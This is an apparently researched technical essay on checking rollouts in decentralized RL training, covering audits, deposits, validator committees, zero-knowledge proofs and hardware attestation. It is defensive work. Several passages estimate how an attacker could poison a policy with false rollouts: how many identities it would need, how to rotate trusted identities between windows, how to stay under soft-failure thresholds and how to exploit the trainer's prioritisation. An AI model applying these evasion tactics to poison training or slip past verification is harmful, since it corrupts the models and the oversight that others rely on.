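Organizers have to pay for the compute used to check rollouts, so they may prefer to audit a random sample. A small sample can make cheating unprofitable, but it can't keep false rollouts out of training, because the trainer still receives the unchecked rollouts.

### The chance of escaping every audit

Suppose a validator audits each rollout with probability $q$, and an audit exposes a false rollout with probability $d$. If the audits are independent, a worker that submits $m$ false rollouts escapes every time with probability

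$$(1-qd)^m.$$

| False rollouts | $q$ = 5%, $d$ = 1 | $q$ = 5%, $d$ = 0.2 | $q$ = 20%, $d$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 11% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 55% | 0.0002% |
| 300 | 0.00002% | 4.9% | Practically 0 |

The chance that a cheating worker goes undetected falls to 5% after about $3/(qd)$ false rollouts. Random audits therefore work well against a worker that cheats all the time but poorly against one that cheats only once. *IMMACULATE* (2026) applies the same reasoning to commercial language-model services. The provider proves cryptographically that it handled a small random subset of requests correctly. This detects large-scale deviations with overwhelming probability.

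The formula assumes that the validator selects individual rollouts. If it instead selected 5% of the uploaded files and checked everything in them, a worker could put 64 false rollouts into four files of 16 and have a 0.95⁴, or 81%, chance of escaping detection. Selecting 5% of the rollouts from every file takes the same compute and reduces that chance to 3.8%. The validator should also select rollouts after the upload, so that the worker can't limit its cheating to those that won't be checked.

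A published detection rate may be the wrong value for $d$. Baser and colleagues found that TOPLOC detected an average of 82.6% of attacks across the several kinds they tested. If one kind changes the hidden states too little to exceed TOPLOC's limits, $d$ is close to zero for that kind, and more audits won't help.

### When cheating stops paying

Let $s$ be the amount a worker saves on each false rollout and $L$ the amount it loses when a validator catches it. On average, it submits $1/(qd)$ false rollouts before that happens, including the one that gives it away, and saves $s/(qd)$ in total. Cheating doesn't pay if this is less than the loss, so the condition for deterrence is

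$$s < qdL.$$

Assume that an honest rollout of 6,000 tokens costs a worker 0.6 cents, or $1 per million tokens. A worker that generates the text with a much smaller model and then runs the policy's prefill over it might spend 0.2 cents and save 0.4. If validators audit 5% of rollouts and detect every false one they audit, the worker is deterred if it loses more than 8 cents when caught. If they audit 1% and detect only a fifth of the false rollouts they audit, the loss has to exceed $2. A modest deposit is enough in both cases. Jaghouar and colleagues rely on this kind of deterrence, arguing that workers have a reason to be honest about every rollout because they don't know which ones the validators will check.

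Audits deter cheating less if a failed check costs the worker only part of its deposit. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies services that work this way. Suppose the deposit is 40 cents, each penalty takes 20% of what remains, and 5% of rollouts are audited with perfect detection. The expected penalty per false rollout is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 40 = 0.4 cents, which just cancels the worker's saving. After one penalty, the deposit falls to 32 cents and the expected penalty to 0.32 cents, so from then on the worker profits on average from each false rollout.

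Shang and colleagues estimate that, in three existing designs, an operator whose deposit only just met the simple condition would earn 1.5% to 8% more by cheating constantly. With 1% audits, 20% penalties and roughly a 5% chance that an operator leaves each day, the deposit has to be at least 3.8% larger to remove this profit. The required increase rises steeply for operators that expect to stay longer.

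Shang and colleagues confirm that taking the whole deposit and expelling the worker also solves the problem. But under that rule, an honest worker would lose its deposit and be expelled after a single false alarm. A worker could also still cheat just before leaving and withdraw its deposit before an audit. Shang and colleagues prevent this by releasing the deposit gradually after a withdrawal request and keeping the unreleased part subject to penalties.

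### Where deterrence fails

The condition $s < qdL$ applies to a worker that wants to save money, but an attacker that wants to change the policy may be willing to lose its deposit.

In the small network that Blagoev and colleagues tested, about 3,840 poisoned completions were enough to put a phrase into nearly every answer. If the validator audits 5% of rollouts and detects every false one it audits, an average of 19 false rollouts get through before it catches one. An attacker that submitted each rollout separately and registered a new identity after every expulsion would therefore need about 202 identities. A deposit of 8 cents is enough to deter the worker that saves compute, but 202 of them would cost this attacker only $16. At $100 each, the deposits would cost about $20,000. A larger model might require more poisoned completions, but the cost of the attack would still depend mainly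 on the price of a new identity.

These checks have a detection rate near zero against an attack that uses genuine samples from the policy, such as selecting unusually long answers, so the attacker would keep its deposit.

Organizers can make a new identity less useful by trusting it less. Templar Research gives more weight to workers with a consistent record, and its trainer uses rollouts only from workers classed as trusted, so a newcomer has to work honestly first. Shang and colleagues propose auditing operators more often when their output or response times look suspicious, and increasing the penalties for those with a poor record. In simulations with deliberately weak starting penalties, this reduced the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%. Both approaches make an attack slower and more expensive, but an attacker can still behave well for a while and earn money by doing so.

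### Checking everything before training

Alternatively, the validators can check every rollout, and the trainer can use only those that pass. A false rollout then gets through with probability $1-d$, however much money the attacker is willing to lose.

The cost depends on how much faster prefill is than generation, for which estimates vary widely:

| Estimate | Speed advantage of checking | Validator GPUs per 100 worker GPUs of the same type |
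|---|---|---|
| Jaghouar and colleagues, INTELLECT-2 | Up to 100 times | 1 or more |
| Prime Intellect, SYNTHETIC-2 | 25 times (median cost) | 4 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 3 to 5 times | 20 to 33 |

The computation needed to check INTELLECT-2's rollouts can also be estimated directly. At 6,000 tokens each, the 4,096 rollouts in a training step contain about 25 million tokens. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in total for a model with 32 billion weights. An A100 running at half its maximum speed performs about 1.56 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would need 2.8 hours, and eight of them would need 21 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues report that collecting a batch of verified rollouts took 22 to 29 minutes after each broadcast of new weights. A single machine with eight A100s could therefore just about check every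 rollout the trainer used. The validators can reduce this work by recomputing the rewards first and dropping groups in which all rewards are equal, since the trainer would discard those groups.

That is a small expense for a run of this size, and it stops an attacker from buying its way past the audits. INTELLECT-2 implemented this only partly. Its trainer read only accepted files, but its validators checked random subsets of the submitted data, so an accepted file could contain rollouts that no validator had examined.

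### Validating before or after the update

Filtering requires the trainer to wait for the validators. In INTELLECT-2, validation typically took less than a minute, under 5% of the time it took to collect a batch, and the workers kept generating in the meantime. Checking every rollout would have taken longer unless the organizers added validators.

In Templar Research's network, grail-v0, the trainer updates the model with rollouts from each six-minute window while validators are still checking a sample of them. This keeps all the machines busy, but the trainer may already have used a false rollout by the time a validator finds it.

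Templar Research argues that a dishonest worker can affect only one window before it is penalized. This is a good argument if the worker wants to save compute, because a two-hour ban costs it 20 windows of pay, far more than it could save in one.

The argument is weaker against an attacker that wants to change the policy. The published run made about 320 updates in 100 windows, or a little over three per window. In the experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, the phrase took about 40 updates to spread, with the attacker supplying a quarter of the completions. At that rate, the attacker would need about 13 windows, so one window of exposure would achieve little. An attacker with a single identity that waited out a ban after each window would need about 250 windows, or 25 hours. But because the one-window limit applies to each identity separately, an attacker with 13 trusted identities could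 use one per window and finish in 78 minutes.

The estimate also assumes that the validators catch each identity after one window. They sample only some of the workers and some of their rollouts, so an identity could last longer. The attacker might also get more than its proportional share of the training data, because the network generates three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer can use, and the trainer gives priority to groups with a high reward per token and a wide spread of advantages. An attacker that writes its own groups could mix short correct answers with failures to score well on both.

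The trainer could undo the damage by returning to the checkpoint from before the false rollouts. However, an attacker could then erase everyone's work since that checkpoint by submitting one obviously false rollout.

### Honest workers who fail a check

In its SYNTHETIC-2 run, Prime Intellect counted 37 wrongful penalties in four million samples. At that rate, a worker with 10,000 fully checked rollouts has a probability of

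$$1-\left(1-\frac{37}{4{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 9\%$$

of at least one wrongful penalty. If the validators audited only 5% of its rollouts, the risk would be about 0.5%. The tests by Ong and colleagues, which had no false positives, were too small to reveal an error rate this low.

False alarms limit how large a deposit can reasonably be. With a $100 deposit and full checking, an honest worker loses an average of 0.09 cents per rollout to false alarms, about 15% of the assumed generation cost of 0.6 cents. With a $1,000 deposit, the average loss is 0.9 cents, which is more than the generation cost, so honest workers would demand higher pay or leave.

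The organizers can reduce the risk of penalizing an honest worker by waiting for a second failure. If false alarms are independent, the chance of a wrongful penalty over 10,000 checked rollouts falls from 9% to 0.4%. A dishonest worker then submits twice as many false rollouts on average before it loses its deposit, so the deposit has to be twice as large to deter it. The validators can still discard every rollout that fails, including the first. An honest worker loses very little when they discard one good rollout, so the threshold for discarding can be much stricter than the threshold for penalizing. A second chance helps less if the false alarms come from a worker's unusual hardware, because that worker will probably fail repeatedly.

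Templar Research's network treats a mismatched hidden-state sketch as a hard failure, which leads directly to a ban, and improbable tokens as a soft failure, which leads to a ban only if it happens often. A hard rule catches cheating sooner, but it is fair only if honest workers almost never fail the test. A soft rule can use a noisier test, but an attacker could deliberately cheat on few enough rollouts to stay below the threshold and avoid a penalty.

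A test with any fixed false-positive rate per rollout will falsely accuse an honest worker that stays long enough. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this with a sequential test that accumulates evidence about a provider and limits the chance of ever flagging an honest one. Under certain conditions, the test is also guaranteed to detect a dishonest provider eventually. The paper is about providers that overstate the number of tokens they bill for, but organizers could apply the same kind of test to soft failures. Eventual detection is acceptable for billing but less so for training, because poisoned rollouts affect the model before the worker is caught.

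### Why validators may skip the work

INTELLECT-2's organizers ran their own validators. If strangers validate as well, they have a reason to skip work, just as workers do. When nearly every rollout is honest, a validator that reports "pass" without checking is nearly always right and saves the compute the check would use. If all validators do this, workers can cheat without being caught. This problem is known as the verifier's dilemma.

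*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that payments alone can't solve it if validators report only success or failure and checking costs anything at all. No such scheme has a stable outcome in which workers always work honestly and validators always check. *opML* (2024) calculates what happens instead in a simple model. Workers cheat with probability

$$\frac{C}{R+L_v},$$

where $C$ is the cost of a check, $R$ the validator's reward for catching a cheat and $L_v$ its loss when it misses one by not checking. If a check costs 0.02 cents, a catch pays 8 cents and a miss costs the validator nothing, workers cheat on 0.25% of rollouts, or about ten per INTELLECT-2 training step. If they cheated less often, checking would no longer pay.

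Organizers can change this by secretly planting rollouts that they know to be false. If a validator loses $1 for passing one, planting one in every 5,000 rollouts makes the expected loss from skipping a check equal to the 0.02 cents it saves. The planted rollouts have to resemble real attacks, or validators could use a quick test that recognizes only the planted ones. Someone also has to create them and keep them secret, so the network still depends on a trusted organizer.

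### Proof of sampling

*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) replaces the validator's verdict with a second computation. One randomly chosen machine answers the request. With probability $p$, the protocol has another random machine answer it too, without showing it the first answer. If the answers match, both machines earn the normal reward. If they differ, the other machines vote on which one was wrong, and that machine pays a penalty. Lazy validation doesn't work because the second machine must compute its own answer.

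They show that honesty is every participant's best strategy if

$$p > \frac{C}{(1-r)(R+S)},$$

where $C$ is the cost of the computation, $R$ the reward, $S$ the penalty and $r$ the largest share of machines under one party's control. With a cost of 0.6 cents, a reward of 0.8 cents, a penalty of $1 and a quarter of the machines in one party's hands, duplicating 0.8% of the requests is enough.

The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that honest machines produce identical output, which Zhang and Wang propose to achieve with fixed-point arithmetic, special software libraries and a shared seed. The second is that two answers match only if both machines are honest or they collude. This assumption fails if two workers independently download the same popular 4-bit copy of the model and use the assigned seed, because their answers will match and both will earn the reward. Also,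 with 0.8% of requests duplicated, more than 99% of an attacker's rollouts would reach the trainer unchecked.

### Committees that must show their work

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, use committees of validators and require evidence that each one did the computation. The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. A random draw that anyone can verify selects one machine to generate the text and several others to check it. All machines do both jobs, and the requests look the same, so a machine can't easily tell when it is checking.
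2. The generating machine commits to its hidden states by publishing a hash of them.
3. Each validator runs a prefill and commits to its own hidden states before it sees the ones it will compare them with. It also commits to a verdict.
4. A second random draw selects a few positions. Each validator has to reveal its numbers there, and a program on a shared ledger compares them with the generating machine's, allowing for rounding. A validator that skipped the prefill has no suitable numbers to reveal and loses part of its deposit.

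The design also rewards validators for consistency with one another. This follows *It Takes Two* (2024), which adapts peer prediction to the verifier's dilemma. Peer prediction is a family of methods for eliciting honest reports when nobody can check them directly.

Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1% as much computation as inference. In their timings, however, a validator's prefill took 33 milliseconds and generation took 1,278, a ratio of 2.6%, and each additional validator adds the same amount of work. Their token check compares each token with the model's most probable one, but reinforcement learning samples tokens at random, so the check would need shared seeds. The chosen thresholds also wrongly rejected 1.9% of honest results. If the errors were independent, a worker submitting 100 honest results would have an 85% chance of at least one false rejection.

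A rejected worker can therefore demand a second check by a larger committee. In the example payments, an accepted worker earns 6 units and a rejected one loses 2. A worker that disputes the rejection ends up with 6 if it wins and −10 if it loses. If the second committee is right 99% of the time, an honest worker that disputes ends up with 5.84 on average and a dishonest one with −9.84, so only honest workers have a reason to dispute.

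This works only if most validators across the whole network are honest, but they don't have to be a majority on every committee. If 30% of validators are dishonest and work together, they have a majority on 22% of random three-member committees. With the same 30%, the second committee needs at least 58 members to be right 99% of the time, by the paper's formula. Each member's prefill takes 2.6% as much compute as generating the text, so 58 prefills would take about one and a half times as much.

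The arrangement still protects payments better than it protects the policy. A worker that submits a false result with the support of those 30% can expect 0.22 × 6 − 0.78 × 2, or about −0.2 units, compared with almost 6 for honest work. That deters anyone who works for the money, but an attacker willing to take the loss still gets about a fifth of its false results accepted. The attacker has no reason to dispute an acceptance, so an honest validator who was outvoted would have to challenge it. Wang and colleagues propose that the validator do this with a zero-knowledge proof of the error.

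## Could zero-knowledge proofs replace audits?

Audits and committees both rely on someone repeating part of the worker's computation. A worker could instead attach a cryptographic proof to each rollout, showing that a particular model produces a particular output from a particular input. The trainer could check the proof for every rollout without running the model, and a worker that used the wrong model would have practically no chance of passing.

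### Validity without secrecy

A proof has to refer to one specific set of weights. It does so through a commitment, a short fingerprint that nobody can later match to different weights. The worker, as the prover, produces a proof for the commitment, the prompt and the output, and the trainer, as the verifier, checks it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list four properties that such a proof should have:

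- Completeness: an honest prover can always produce a proof that passes.
- Soundness: a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of passing.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the secret data, which usually means the weights.
- Succinctness: the size of the proof and the work of checking it grow more slowly than the computation.

Zero knowledge matters to a company that sells access to a private model, because it keeps the weights secret. In a decentralized run, the trainer produced the weights and every worker has a copy, so the trainer needs proofs that are sound and take little compute to check, but they don't have to be zero-knowledge. One of the fastest current proof systems leaves zero knowledge out.

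The trainer can also compute the commitment itself and publish it with each checkpoint. This would distinguish neighbouring checkpoints, which activation hashes can hardly tell apart. Two checkpoints that differ in a single weight have different commitments, so neither a worker with version 99 nor an attacker with a slightly fine-tuned copy can produce a valid proof for version 100.

### From a forward pass to a proof

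Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a prime, so the prover first has to turn the model's weights and activations into integers. With a scale factor of 65,536, for example, a weight of 0.0123 becomes 806. The prime has to be larger than any number in the computation. Modulo 11, 14 and 3 are the same, and a prover could use such a match to pass off a wrong result. Older systems use primes of around 254 bits, which leave plenty of room but are slow to compute with. Newer ones use primes of 31 to 64 bits and have to make sure no sum gets too large.

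The prover then commits to the weights and intermediate results. Later it can open a commitment, which means revealing one value computed from the data and showing that the value is consistent with the fingerprint.

For matrix products, the prover uses the sum-check protocol. Each number in a matrix product is a sum of smaller products, such as 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. To prove this sum, the prover draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line $a(x) = 2 + x$ gives 2 at $x = 0$ and 3 at $x = 1$, and $b(x) = 4 + x$ gives 4 and 5. The prover multiplies the two and sends the result:

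$$g(x) = (2+x)(4+x) = x^2 + 6x + 8.$$

The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 15 = 23$. It then picks a random number, say 10, and calculates $g(10) = 168$. Finally, the prover opens its commitments to $a$ and $b$ at 10, which gives 12 and 14, and the verifier checks that their product is 168.

Suppose the prover claims the sum is 24. It has to send a different polynomial, such as $x^2 + 7x + 8$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 24. At 10 this polynomial gives 178, but the commitments still give 168. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at most at two points, so the prover succeeds only if the verifier happens to pick one of those points. Real systems pick from so many numbers that this practically never happens.

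For longer sums, the two sides repeat the procedure, and each round halves the number of terms. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The verifier can check a whole matrix product with one such procedure by combining the numbers in a matrix with random coefficients. If the matrices have $m \times n$ and $n \times p$ entries, the prover's extra work grows with $mn + np$, whereas the multiplication takes about $mnp$ steps.

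Functions such as the exponentials in softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, aren't sums of products. For these, the two sides agree on a table of valid inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. Take a table with the entries 1, 2 and 5, and a prover that used 2 twice and 5 once. Then

$$\frac{1}{X+2} + \frac{1}{X+2} + \frac{1}{X+5} = \frac{0}{X+1} + \frac{2}{X+2} + \frac{1}{X+5}$$

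holds for every $X$. The left side lists the values the prover used, and the right side counts how often each table entry occurs. If the prover had used a 3, the left side would contain $1/(X+3)$, and no counts on the right could make up for it. The verifier tests the equation at a random $X$.

The prover links these checks, starting at the model's output. Each layer's proof reduces a claim about the layer's output to claims about its input and weights, until the only claims left are about the prompt and the committed weights.

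Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain why proving takes so long. The intermediate values add up to far more data than the weights, and the prover has to account for all of it and commit to much of it. The prover also gives up the fast low-precision arithmetic that GPUs are built for. The lookups are often the slowest part. In tests by Liang and colleagues, softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time.

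### What zkLLM cost

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, describe the first proof system designed specifically for large language models. They tested it on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, with texts of 2,048 tokens and one A100. For Llama 2 13B, they report:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights (once per model) | 986 seconds |
| Prove one forward pass | 803 seconds |
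| Check the proof | 3.95 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 188 kilobytes |

To handle softmax, zkLLM splits each exponent into five digits with 65,536 possible values each. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so a few small tables can replace a single table with $2^{80}$ entries. The prover proves the normalization indirectly, by showing that each row of probabilities adds up to 1 within a small tolerance, so a dishonest prover could change the probabilities slightly and still pass.

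Ong and colleagues give very different times in their paper on TOPLOC, writing that zkLLM takes 986 seconds to generate a proof and 803 seconds to validate it. In zkLLM's own results, these are the times for committing and proving, and checking a proof takes about four seconds, so the labels in the TOPLOC paper must be wrong.

They also multiply both figures by the number of tokens and conclude that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to validate. But the 803 seconds already cover 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token.

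### One pass for a finished text

Multiplying by the number of tokens would make sense if the worker had to prove each decoding step separately. The proof for token 501 would cover the first 500 tokens, the proof for token 502 would cover nearly the same computation again, and so on.

Once a text is finished, a single pass over it gives the scores for every token, as in a validator's prefill. In exact integer arithmetic, prefill and decode give identical numbers. The worker can therefore prove that single pass and then show, at each position, that the next token follows from the scores.

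This changes the estimate for an INTELLECT-2 training step enormously. The table assumes 4,096 rollouts of 6,000 tokens and a single GPU:

| Calculation | Time per rollout | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| 986 seconds for every token | 68 days | 770 years |
| 986 seconds for every rollout | 16 minutes | 47 days |
| 803 seconds for every 2,048 tokens | 39 minutes | 112 days |

The first two rows mistakenly use zkLLM's commitment time. The second also doesn't account for a 6,000-token rollout being about three times as long as the texts in zkLLM's tests. The third row is the most reasonable but still too low for INTELLECT-2, because zkLLM's model had only 13 billion parameters and the computation needed for attention grows faster than the length of the text.

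In reinforcement learning, the commitment must also be recomputed at every step, because each step produces a new model. Liang and colleagues measured commitment times of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on an A100. At that rate, a 32-billion-parameter model would take 66 to 76 minutes, while INTELLECT-2 collected a batch of rollouts in 22 to 29 minutes. To keep up, the trainer would have to spread the work over several GPUs or use a faster kind of commitment.

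### Faster systems

Many of the newer systems have proved only small models. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports a proving time of 599 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, compared with 3,601 seconds for an earlier system on the same hardware. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) proves a model with 250,000 parameters in 14 seconds on a laptop. *NanoZK* (2026) measured proofs of complete transformer blocks only up to a width of 128, a sixth of GPT-2's, and projected the times for larger ones.

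Systems for larger models have become much faster. Solberg, of the company MoonMath.ai, built one called Sable, which proves a model with 32 billion parameters on a single workstation GPU (Solberg (2026), in *Sable*). Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic for a model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion. The table adds zkGPT, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, and three systems from the survey by Xia and colleagues:

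| System | Model | Hardware | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | A100 | 0.39 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Server CPU | 0.68 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | Server CPU | 0.34 to 0.47 |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | Server CPU | 0.30 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | H100 | 0.019 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 0.009 |

The developers reported these numbers themselves, using different hardware and security levels, and the one for Attestable comes from a company blog post. Speed also depends on the length of the text. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), DeepProve's software running on GPT-2 took 104 seconds for 16 tokens, or 6.5 seconds per token. Proving 32 tokens took only 1.8 times as long as proving 4, because much of the work is the same for any length. A system that looks slow on a short text may therefore take much less time per token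 on a long one.

Sable is the best match for INTELLECT-2 because its tests use a model of the same size and include long texts. A proof took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for 16,384. By interpolation, proving a 6,000-token rollout would take about 137 seconds, and proving the 4,096 rollouts in a training step would take about 6.5 days on one GPU. Proving four texts together reduces the time per token by about a third.

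To finish in 25 minutes, the workers would need about 370 of these GPUs just for proofs. A single machine with eight A100s could check the same rollouts by prefill in 21 minutes. At Solberg's GPU prices, proving a rollout would cost about 9.5 cents, roughly 16 times the 0.6 cents assumed earlier for generating it. The workers could reduce this cost by skipping proofs for groups that the trainer would discard.

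The prover also needs up to 188 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which few volunteers' computers have. A proof for 4,096 tokens takes up 135 mebibytes, so a training step would add well over half a terabyte of uploads. Checking such a proof takes 19 seconds on one CPU core, while directly checking a 6,000-token rollout takes an A100 about 2.5 seconds. Proofs would therefore save the organizers some GPU time but require far more of it from the workers.

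### What the proof has to cover

A proof covers only the statement that the organizers ask for. A valid proof that the model ran over a text doesn't rule out the prefill–decode split, so the statement also has to include the choice of tokens. Most of the six assertions that a worker makes can go into it:

| Assertion | How the statement can cover it |
|---|---|
| This prompt | The assigned prompt is a public input |
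| This model and this version | The trainer's commitment identifies the weights |
| This precision | The statement defines every rounding step |
| Honest sampling | It includes the seed, the temperature and the stopping rule |
| This reward | The trainer runs the answer checker itself |

Sable's proof covers sampling. The software derives its random numbers from a value that the client supplies, and the proof shows that each token follows from the scores and the random number, and that the text ended where the stopping rule required. FlashProve has serious gaps for reinforcement learning. According to Solberg, it doesn't check sampling. By default, a proof covers only one token, the most probable one after the given text. An optional mode checks every token in a reply, but by a looser rule, and it accepts a reply that the worker cut short as a complete, shorter one.

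Liang and colleagues instead prove the probability that the committed model assigns to a given text. This would give the organizers a certified version of the cross-entropy test. But Karvonen and colleagues showed that a worker can defeat that test by adjusting the temperature of a substitute model, and proving that the average cross-entropy is correct wouldn't prevent this.

If the statement being proved includes the seed, the worker has only one valid completion for each prompt, and an attacker can no longer exploit near-ties. Solberg calculates a soundness error of $2^{-103}$, roughly the chance that one attempt at a false proof succeeds. A worker could still withhold whole groups. For agents, the proof would also have to take the tool output as given, so someone else would have to vouch for that output.

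### The proved model isn't the trained model

INTELLECT-2's workers generate text in bfloat16, but Sable's proofs cover an integer version of the model, which uses 8-bit numbers for matrix products and lookup tables for nonlinear functions. A fixed program converts each bfloat16 checkpoint, so everyone gets the same integer model, but its output differs from the original's. On a standard set of Wikipedia texts, the two models had the same most probable next token at 86.3% of positions. That's a bigger difference than Karvonen and colleagues found between honest machines.

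A worker therefore can't generate a rollout with ordinary software and prove it afterwards. It has to use the integer model from the start. This change of model may matter less for answer quality. With two newer Qwen3 models, accuracy stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. zkLLM lost even less. For the 13-billion-parameter model, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 6.520 to 6.528. But zkLLM's arithmetic uses much larger numbers and is much slower.

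The FP8 experiments by Xi and colleagues showed that good test scores don't guarantee a model will work for reinforcement learning. The trainer could at least correct for the difference between the integer model and the one being trained, because the organizers would know exactly which model wrote the text. Nobody seems to have tried this correction with the integer models in these proof systems.

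An exact integer model also allows a much simpler check. Integer sums don't depend on the order of addition, so different GPUs get identical results as long as no number overflows. A trusted validator could replay each rollout exactly with a single prefill, without EigenAI's hardware restrictions or the slow arithmetic of RepOps. By contrast, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, according to Solberg.

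For organizers like Prime Intellect, who have the weights and their own GPUs, exact rerunning would therefore provide nearly the same assurance with a small fraction of the computation. Proofs make more sense when whoever needs convincing can't run the model or doesn't trust any validator, as in a network whose validators are strangers. A lazy validator can't approve a false rollout if everyone else can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

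### Opening random paths

Several groups have tried to avoid the cost of a full proof by checking only part of the computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the prover commit to all the activations in a forward pass with a Merkle tree. This is a tree of hashes in which the hash at the top depends on every value at the bottom. To open one value, the prover sends it along with the neighbouring hashes on its path to the top. The check then goes like this:

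1. The verifier picks a random number in the output.
2. The prover opens that number and all the activations that feed into it.
3. The verifier recomputes the number from these activations and the correct weights.
4. It picks one of the activations at random and repeats the check one layer down, until it reaches the input.

Checking a path is more complicated than checking activations at random places, but a path always includes the later layers, which is where two different models mainly differed in the experiments. Random checks in early layers often passed even when the models were different. A path also ends at the input, which the prover can't change.

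The method reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but its guarantee is weaker. The verifier can detect a model that behaves very differently from the correct one, a property Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. They tested the method on an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, and the path test always caught the substitute when the models behaved very differently. They also tried to forge activations in several ways, such as searching for values that would lead to a chosen output, and these attempts failed. These experiments don't prove that every forgery would fail.

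A worker may need only a small intervention to change the policy. Suppose it alters one activation out of 4,096 in one layer and computes everything else correctly. In a simple network where each layer feeds fully into the next, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting that activation, so the verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of detection. A worker that uses a neighbouring checkpoint changes nearly every activation, but only slightly. The verifier has to allow for rounding in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so each number it recomputes might still pass.

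*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples whole layers instead of paths and proves those cryptographically. It covers models from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, although the largest test was a single run. Sampling whole layers has the same weakness. If the worker tampers with one layer and the verifier has a tenth of the layers proved, the verifier misses the change nine times out of ten. The choice of layers must also be out of the worker's control. If it depends only on the worker's own commitment, the worker can keep making small changes to the commitment until the choice leaves out the layers it tampered with. In a training run, the organizers could prevent this by supplying a random number after the worker has committed.

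### TensorCommitments

The method that Baser and colleagues compared with TOPLOC is another partial proof. It arranges the commitments in a tree that preserves the shape of the model's data, such as separate dimensions for layers and attention heads. The prover can compute these commitments faster than if it first flattened the data into one long list. For Llama 2, the method added 0.97% to the prover's running time, and checking took 0.12% as long as inference.

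The low overhead depends on two conditions. First, someone has to generate the system's public parameters from a secret number and keep that number hidden, because anyone who knows it can open a commitment to a false value. This is a problem in a network without a trusted party, but INTELLECT-2's organizers could do the setup themselves. Second, the verifier examines only some layers, which an algorithm picks by how much they are likely to affect the output, so the chance of missing a false result depends on where the worker cheated. The commitments are practically impossible to forge, but they show only that the worker didn't change its activations after committing to them. As Baser and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show where the activations came from.

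Checking the activations also cannot detect the prefill–decode split on its own, because the activations the worker commits to are genuine. To rule out the split, the verifier must also check each token against the final scores and an assigned seed. Unless the model uses exact arithmetic, that check has to allow for rounding error, which brings back the problem of near-ties.

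## Could trusted hardware vouch for the worker?

Some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running, using a key that the machine's owner can't normally read. A validator can check this statement, a procedure called remote attestation, instead of repeating the computation or waiting for a slow proof. But it has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering.

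Attestation is part of confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a program's memory and blocks access from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the processor also disables debugging features so the machine's owner can't use them to monitor or alter the program. Running a language model this way requires a CPU and a GPU that both support it. The server CPU uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV to protect a confidential virtual machine, an isolated system that runs the software, and the GPU has a matching mode that extends the protection to the model's calculations.

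### From a fused key to a signed report

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU does this. NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret, so they partly relied on intercepting messages between the driver and the chip. The main steps are:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into the chip that no other chip has. It also issues a certificate that lets others check the key's signatures.
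2. When the GPU starts, it checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware. It then derives a second key, the attestation key, from the burned-in secret and hashes of the firmware. Different firmware would produce a different key.
3. On request, the GPU writes a report with hashes of components such as its firmware and configuration (the measurements), and signs it with the attestation key.
4. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
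5. The verifier downloads the expected measurements for this driver and firmware from NVIDIA and compares them with the report. If one doesn't match, the GPU fails.

The CPU signs a similar report containing a hash of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. A validator needs both reports. It should also send a random number for the machine to include in them, so that a worker can't replay old reports.

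### What a report has to cover

A valid GPU report shows that a genuine chip is running approved firmware in its protected mode. It doesn't cover the language model, so a worker could pass this check while running a model a twentieth of the agreed size. The organizers have to connect the reports to each rollout:

| What needs covering | How the organizers can cover it |
|---|---|
| Inference engine and sampler | They are part of the software that the CPU measures at launch |
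| Weights | The measured software compares each checkpoint with the trainer's checksum and refuses to run any other |
| Prompt and seed | The measured software derives them by the organizers' rule |
| Output | The measured software signs the tokens together with all of the above |

The launch measurement can't include the weights unless the machine restarts after every training step. The validator therefore relies on the measured software to check each new download.

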